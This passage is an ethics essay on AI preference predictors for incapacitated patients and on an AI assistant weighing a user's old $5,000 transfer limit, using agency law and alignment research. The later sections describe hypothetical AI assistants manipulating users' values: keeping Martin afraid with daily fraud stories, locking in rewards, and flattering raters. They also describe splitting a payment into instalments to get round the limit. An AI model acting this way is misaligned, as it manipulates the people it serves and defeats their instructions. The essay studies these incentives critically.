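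One reply is that relatives have the same problem, since they too rely on memories of old conversations. This is only partly right, because a daughter who may remember what her mother said ten years ago can also see that her mother now enjoys the garden. The model has that information only if someone enters it.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes predicting a patient's preferences about a future illness from predicting the preferences of the person she will become. A better program might predict both. But *AI-assisted rational decision-making* argues that even an accurate forecast of how someone's values will change does not settle whether the old or the new values should count.

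One remedy would be to give recent material more weight. Marchegiani tests this with the imaginary case of Alice, who needs life support after a car crash. For most of her life she belonged to a church that condemned withdrawing life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this teaching. Recently she told a close friend that she had doubts, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. If she sent her family 20 messages with the old view in her last year and her friend six with the new one, even a model trained only on that year would have more than three times as many examples of the old view as of the new one.

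In dementia, developers would also have to choose a cutoff for the recent material. They would side with Dworkin if they excluded everything the patient said after losing capacity, and be closer to Dresser if they included it and gave it extra weight. They would then be deciding the central dispute about directives through a software setting, perhaps without the family ever knowing.

Earp and colleagues also suggest that the model should report how confident it is. In the kidney test, GPT-4's average confidence was 75.6 out of 100 with one earlier choice and about 79 with five, close to its accuracy. This is encouraging, but a program could achieve the same match by giving every patient the same figure. The confidence also concerns only what the earlier self would have said. Even if a model were 95% sure that Margo would once have refused antibiotics, her doctors would still have to decide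 whether that should govern her care now.

The most promising reply is to have a human proxy treat the output only as evidence. Marchegiani would go further and replace the prediction with a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and quotes them with their dates and sources. Alice's proxy could then read what she told her friend as well as what she told her family, and judge which she meant. But the search might reveal to her family the doubts she was hiding from them. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

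Quoting a person's remarks accurately does not make them a directive. Funer and Hempeler cite Buchanan and Brock's point that a directive is an act of deciding, not just evidence of what someone would have decided. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* reports an Italian ethics committee's similar warning that digital traces and recorded conversations do not automatically count as an expressed wish. Dworkin's right to precedent autonomy also requires an actual past decision. His welfare argument could still support following a prediction, since old emails may reveal a person's critical interests, but it was the weaker of his two arguments. A prediction should therefore carry less weight than a directive when weighed against the interests of a contented patient.

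Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if a personalised predictor of patients' preferences worked well, relatives and doctors might feel obliged, or be legally obliged, to follow it even when they thought something else would be best for the patient. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for somebody else about using such a predictor. Twenty-one supported the idea, but a common view was that surrogates should control how treatment decisions are made. The other five would not use one, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

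If an AI predicts that a mother would once have wanted to refuse antibiotics, her daughter should be free to accept that the prediction is probably right and still agree to the treatment. English law would allow this, because without a binding directive the decision depends on the mother's best interests. The orthodox American approach, which puts substituted judgment before best interests, might not allow it if the prediction were good enough to serve as substituted judgment.

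## AI assistants acting on old instructions after the user's life has changed

An AI assistant that pays bills and answers messages often has standing instructions that the user gave and has not withdrawn. These are closer to an advance directive than a prediction based on old emails is, because the prediction is only a guess about what the user would have chosen. But standing instructions can also remain in effect after the circumstances they were meant for have changed.

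Martin, a hypothetical user, nearly lost his savings five years ago to a caller posing as his bank. He then told the assistant that manages his accounts never to transfer more than $5,000 to anyone. He has since had a stroke and can't climb the stairs, and a builder wants $18,000 to put in a bathroom on the ground floor. What the assistant should do depends mainly on whether Martin can still make his own decisions and whether he has said anything about the old limit.

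### If Martin can decide and disagrees with the limit

Suppose Martin's speech is slow but he understands what the bathroom costs, and he tells the assistant to pay the builder. A competent patient can override her own directive. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, gives the person they act for, the principal, much the same power. Under the standard American rules, set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent must comply with the principal's lawful instructions, and the principal can revoke the agent's authority even if they earlier agreed otherwise.

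The assistant should therefore pay, once it has checked that the request is Martin's and that the account belongs to the builder. A doctor can see who is refusing the ventilator, but an assistant may have only typed words to go on. Those could come from a carer who knows Martin's password, or from Martin while a swindler on the phone tells him what to type. The assistant shouldn't use these checks to make him prove that the bathroom is a good idea, or treat slow speech as a sign of incapacity. It should also ask whether he wants to lift the limit once or for good.

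### If he can decide but has said nothing

Now suppose Martin has forgotten the limit. The builder's invoice arrives by email, and the assistant has a separate standing instruction to pay household bills.

Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent has authority only if, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed that the principal wants the act done. Authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. But the Maine Legislature's *§5-910. Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* lets an agent keep using a power of attorney no matter how long ago the principal signed it, unless the document sets a limit.

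This rule about changed circumstances can only take authority away. If Martin had told the assistant to renew his ski club membership every autumn, his stroke would be a good reason to stop. But the $5,000 limit is a restriction, and evidence that he would no longer want it does not give the assistant permission to spend $18,000. English doctors who set aside a refusal because of unforeseen circumstances can then treat the patient in her best interests, but an assistant has no similar general permission to use Martin's money in his best interests.

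Agents do have some room for judgment. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an employee whose boss wants a document delivered 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The employee picks a $150 courier over others costing $100 and $75. His authority to do this depends on what he reasonably believed his boss wanted. But the boss left the choice of courier open, whereas Martin named a figure. The assistant also shouldn't pay the builder in four instalments of $4,500, because that would respect the wording of the limit but defeat its purpose.

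Unlike most doctors following an advance directive, the assistant can ask the user what they want now. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that an agent must not silently replace a user's authorised priorities with patterns it has learned. Even if Martin has approved every household bill for five years, that pattern doesn't cancel an explicit limit he set.

The same paper warns that AI agents may compress context when they pass a task to one another. "No transfers over $5,000, because of that phone call" might become "dislikes large payments". Nobody could then tell whether the builder was the sort of payee Martin had in mind. Assistants should therefore keep the original wording of an instruction, with its date and any reason the user gave.

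Because people often don't notice that their wishes have changed, the assistant should ask Martin how he wants to handle large payments before it shows him the old instruction, as in a review of a living will. But if it asks too often, a tired man reviewing two hundred old instructions after a stroke will start approving them unread. The assistant can wait to ask about an instruction until that instruction is about to matter. When a mistake would be easy to undo, such as an extra loaf in the grocery order, the assistant can use its judgment and tell him what it did.

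### If he can no longer decide

Incapacity brings a living will into effect, but it ends an ordinary agent's authority. Under the American Law Institute's rule, a principal who loses the capacity to do something can no longer have an agent do it for them. Meiklejohn explains in the *Indiana Law Journal* that an agent should have no authority if the principal can't understand the agent's acts and approve or disapprove of them. The rule also applies outside the United States; CLIC, a Hong Kong legal information site, cites the 1910 case *Yonge v Toynbee* for it.

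People can avoid this result by signing a durable power of attorney, under which the agent's authority either continues after the principal loses capacity or begins then. Martin's instruction is not one, since he was thinking about fraud, not incapacity. He probably couldn't have given such a power to software anyway. In its analysis of a power-of-attorney bill, the Michigan Legislature defines a "person" who can hold delegated authority as an individual, a corporation or another legal entity.

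*Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents under the common law, but suggests that the case for applying agency law may be stronger for more autonomous systems. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, the only plausible legal agent is the company that provides the assistant. The software has no assets to pay for its mistakes, and it follows its developer's instructions ahead of the user's. On that view, the company's authority would end only once it had notice of Martin's incapacity. It is unclear whether a hospital letter that only the software has read would count as notice.

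Desai and Riedl propose using agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, rather than applying it directly to software. The incapacity rule is useful in this way. They quote an official comment that the principal's right of control "presupposes that the principal retains the capacity" to assess the agent, instruct it and dismiss it. If Martin can do none of these things, nobody is supervising the assistant, however closely it follows his old instructions.

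An assistant that stopped work at the first sign of a user's confusion would leave the rent and electricity unpaid. The law avoids this by requiring somebody to establish the incapacity first. Under the American Law Institute's rule, an agent keeps their authority until they have notice either of a permanent loss of capacity or of a court's finding that the principal is incapable. In Florida, according to Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 709.2109*, a power of attorney is suspended while a court considers whether the principal has lost capacity, although usually not if the agent is the principal's spouse, parent, child or grandchild.

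Nobody has assessed Martin's capacity, and an assistant could not do so reliably. Suppose an assistant serves 10,000 older users, 100 of whom can no longer manage their money. It looks for repeated payments and muddled messages, and it correctly flags 90 of the 100. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, it will flag 585 people, of whom only about 15% lack capacity. Freezing every flagged account would mostly harm people who can still make their own decisions. A sensible assistant would keep paying regular bills, hold back unusual payments that it could not reverse, and contact someone the user had chosen for this purpose.

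If Martin has lost capacity, the assistant still can't pay the builder, because nobody with authority has approved it. His daughter could approve it if she held a durable power of attorney. She should consider why he set the limit. He was afraid of swindlers, and she has met the builder, so his reason doesn't apply. If he had set it to save money for his grandchildren, she would have to weigh that wish against his present need for a bathroom. That conflict resembles the one over Margo, with less at stake.

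Martin could plan for this by naming the person and the event that would give her authority, but he should not define the event too narrowly. Greenleaf Trust's *Agents Amending Trusts* (2026) describes a Kentucky case in which an agent's power was meant to begin when the principal lost capacity. A court had appointed a guardian for the principal, and two or three doctors had found that she lacked capacity, but the agent still had no power because the document's own condition had not been met. The newsletter gives "my treating physician" as an example of wording that can be impossible to satisfy.

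Some designers have considered what should happen after the user dies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) is design fiction about software agents that keep operating on a blockchain after their owner's death. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a research prototype, the user's signed will becomes unalterable at death, and the system keeps it separate from the memories the agent continues to accumulate. That separation would help Martin too, because nobody could mistake the assistant's inferences for his decisions. But making his instructions permanent would be wrong while he is alive, since what the assistant does can still please or distress him.

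### If he asked to be held to it

Martin might have added, "If I ever tell you to lift this limit, refuse, because I'll have a crook on the other line." This is a self-binding instruction like Nadia's. If he is delirious when he asks to lift the limit, the assistant should refuse, for the same reasons that doctors may admit Nadia.

If he is competent, a permanent refusal is much harder to defend. Agency law makes some powers irrevocable, but only to protect the holder of the power or a third party, such as a lender who needs security for a debt. It does not make them irrevocable to protect a principal from his own later decisions. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) says that an account of preference change must include people's higher-order preferences about what to want, but that a weak one should not automatically override a strong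 ordinary preference. This usefully corrects Davis, who would let the higher-order preference decide.

A delay that Martin chose in advance is a good compromise. Forty-eight hours would stop most telephone frauds and hardly inconvenience a builder. An assistant's refusal is also milder than a psychiatrist's, because Martin can go to the bank himself, whereas Nadia can't leave a locked ward. That difference shrinks as he depends more on the assistant, and if it controls his only practical way of paying anyone, its refusal is close to taking his money away.

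### Carroll's model of changing values

Developers usually train an AI system to maximise a reward, a number that represents how much people want an outcome. They generally assume that what people want stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their example is an imaginary user who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that request and help her order fast food.

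The model contains the possible states of the world, the possible states of the user's mind and the actions the assistant can take. Each state of mind has its own reward function, which assigns a value to whatever happens. The model also gives the probability of each next state, of both the world and the user's mind, after each action. Martin can therefore value the same payment differently at different times, and the assistant's actions can affect what he comes to value.

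Somebody then has to choose whose values the assistant should maximise. If θₜ is the user's state of mind in period t, and R with that subscript is the matching reward function, three of the options are:

- **Initial reward**: add up R_θ₀ over all periods, so that the user's values at the start judge everything.
- **Real-time reward**: add up R_θₜ, so that the user's values in each period judge that period.
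- **Final reward**: add up R_θ_H, so that the user's values at the end, after H periods, judge everything, including what happened before they changed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the limit (option A) is worth 10 per period to Martin before the stroke and 2 after it. Dropping the limit (option B) is worth 0 before and 6 after. There is one period before the stroke and five after it.

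| Plan | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60 | 20 | 12 |
| Always B | 0 | 30 | 36 |
| A before the stroke, B after | 10 | 40 | 32 |

Judged by his initial values, always keeping the limit scores 60 and always dropping it scores 0. An assistant that maximised this total would enforce the limit for five years against a competent man's wishes, which goes further than Dworkin would. Judged by his final values, always dropping the limit scores 36 and always keeping it scores 12, so an assistant using those values should have dropped it even before the stroke, when he badly wanted the protection. Under real-time reward, the sensible plan of keeping the limit while he wants it and dropping it afterwards scores highest, at 40.

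### Incentives to keep users the same or to change them

Real-time reward looks much worse once the assistant can influence what Martin wants. The assistant can't prevent a stroke, but suppose his values would change because he was gradually becoming less afraid of fraud. Keeping the limit scores 60 in real time if he never changes, but the best possible score is 40 if he does. The assistant therefore scores higher by keeping him frightened, even if his fear is unreasonable, perhaps by showing him a story about swindlers every morning. If dropping the limit were later worth 15 per period instead of 6, the best score after a change would be 10 + 75 = 85, and the assistant would score higher by talking him out of his caution, even if his fear was reasonable.

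Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. An assistant that shows him one loses 100 points at first and gains 100 in each later period, so converting him yields a net gain of 100 points over three periods. They argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time work much like this.

An assistant cannot alter a person's initial values, but relying on them can still give it an incentive to influence him. If a less fearful Martin would drop the limit himself, the total judged by his initial values would fall from 60 to 10, so the assistant has a strong incentive to stop him from changing. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of result reward lock-in. An assistant that relies on initial values can also push someone towards a change he will regret. In one of their examples, Derek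 longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and an assistant that followed his first ambition would urge him into it and keep him there.

Under final reward, the assistant has the most freedom because it can influence the user in any way that leaves them satisfied at the end. Alice's assistant could soothe her health worries until she ate fast food without guilt. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the common method of training language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, because people rate answers after reading them and flattery can raise the ratings.

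They compare eight objectives and find faults in all of them. The most cautious allows a plan only if every set of values the user might come to have rates it at least as high as the assistant's doing nothing. In Martin's case, the result depends on what counts as doing nothing. If it means leaving the limit in place, dropping the limit after the stroke fails the test, because his initial values score that plan at 10 and leaving the limit alone at 60. If it means having no limit at all, even a limit that lasts only until the stroke fails, because his final values score it at 32 and having no limit at 36. The test therefore favors the default in both cases. It protects each of Martin's selves from harm by the assistant, but it can leave his present self without a bathroom.

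The model makes these incentives easy to see, but it cannot show whose values should count. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and add that the difficulty would remain even if developers knew exactly what a person wanted at every moment. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose values change, even without a general theory of how to do it.

### Helping a person instead of a series of selves

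One could try to combine the columns of the table with Pettigrew's weighted average. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to treating a user as a collection of time-slices, both because of the familiar problem of how much each slice should count and because the method ignores a person's practical unity, for which the paper cites Korsgaard.

Martin's case supports the second objection. He is one person who remembers the phone call that frightened him five years ago and now needs a bathroom suited to his disability, and he can decide for himself how much the old danger still matters. An assistant that compromised between his earlier and present wishes would be making a decision that belongs to him. The objection is weaker if he has lost capacity, because he can then no longer weigh his past fears against his present needs.

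Another suggestion is to follow the preferences Martin would have if he were better informed. This works when he has made a factual mistake, such as thinking the builder is unlicensed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it does not help when someone's values have changed, because the new values may be no better informed than the old ones.

They think developers should aim for the ideal of a good assistant instead of anyone's preferences. A good assistant does not assume it knows what the user wants, and it is wary of applying a preference from one situation to another. It helps people make hard choices without pretending to know the right answer, and it lets their values develop without manipulating them. This fits Martin's case, because a rule he made about strangers on the telephone may not extend to a builder in his kitchen.

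Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give less help with Alice's case. They say that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, which seems to favour refusing to order the fast food, but also that a good assistant respects her autonomy, which seems to favour ordering it. They leave the details of this ideal for society to work out. Agency law has already settled part of this, since a competent principal can revoke her instructions, and it seems right to let Alice do the same after reminding her what she originally asked for.

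### Limits on how assistants change people

An assistant that works for someone for years will probably influence what they want, even if nobody intends it. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) expect this influence to grow as assistants become more personal and people come to feel they have a relationship with them. They also say researchers have done surprisingly little to measure it. If Martin drops his limit after talking to an assistant every day for five years, it may be hard to tell how much of the change was his own.

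Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that developers should govern this influence, since they cannot eliminate it. They propose that an assistant should try to improve the user's well-being only within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence**: it should not set people's immediate wants against their longer-term commitments.
- **Reflective endorsement**: the user, looking back at the end, should not strongly prefer some other course that was readily available.
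- **Bounded influence**: it should not move the user's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity**: it should not make the user's factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty**: the less sure it is of what the user wants, the more it should keep his options open.

The constraint on factual beliefs is probably the most useful because, whichever of Martin's selves one favours, it rules out an assistant exaggerating the risk of fraud to keep him cautious. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, since an assistant could satisfy it by persuading Martin to approve. Kanwal and Tran rely on the other constraints to prevent that.

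Kanwal and Tran's formula for bounded influence needs more work. It adds up, over every period, the distance between the user's expected preferences with the assistant and without it. If the total allowed is 10 and the assistant helps Martin become slightly less anxious, a lasting shift of 0.5, he will exceed the total after twenty periods, even though his preferences have not shifted again. The formula therefore penalises influence for lasting, even when it does him good. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction, and they do not specify how large the limits should be.

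Keeping options open is the easiest of the five to apply to an old instruction. If Martin is in hospital and the builder is about to give Martin's place to another customer, the assistant could pay a refundable $500 deposit, which is within the limit, and ask Martin about the rest when he is well enough.
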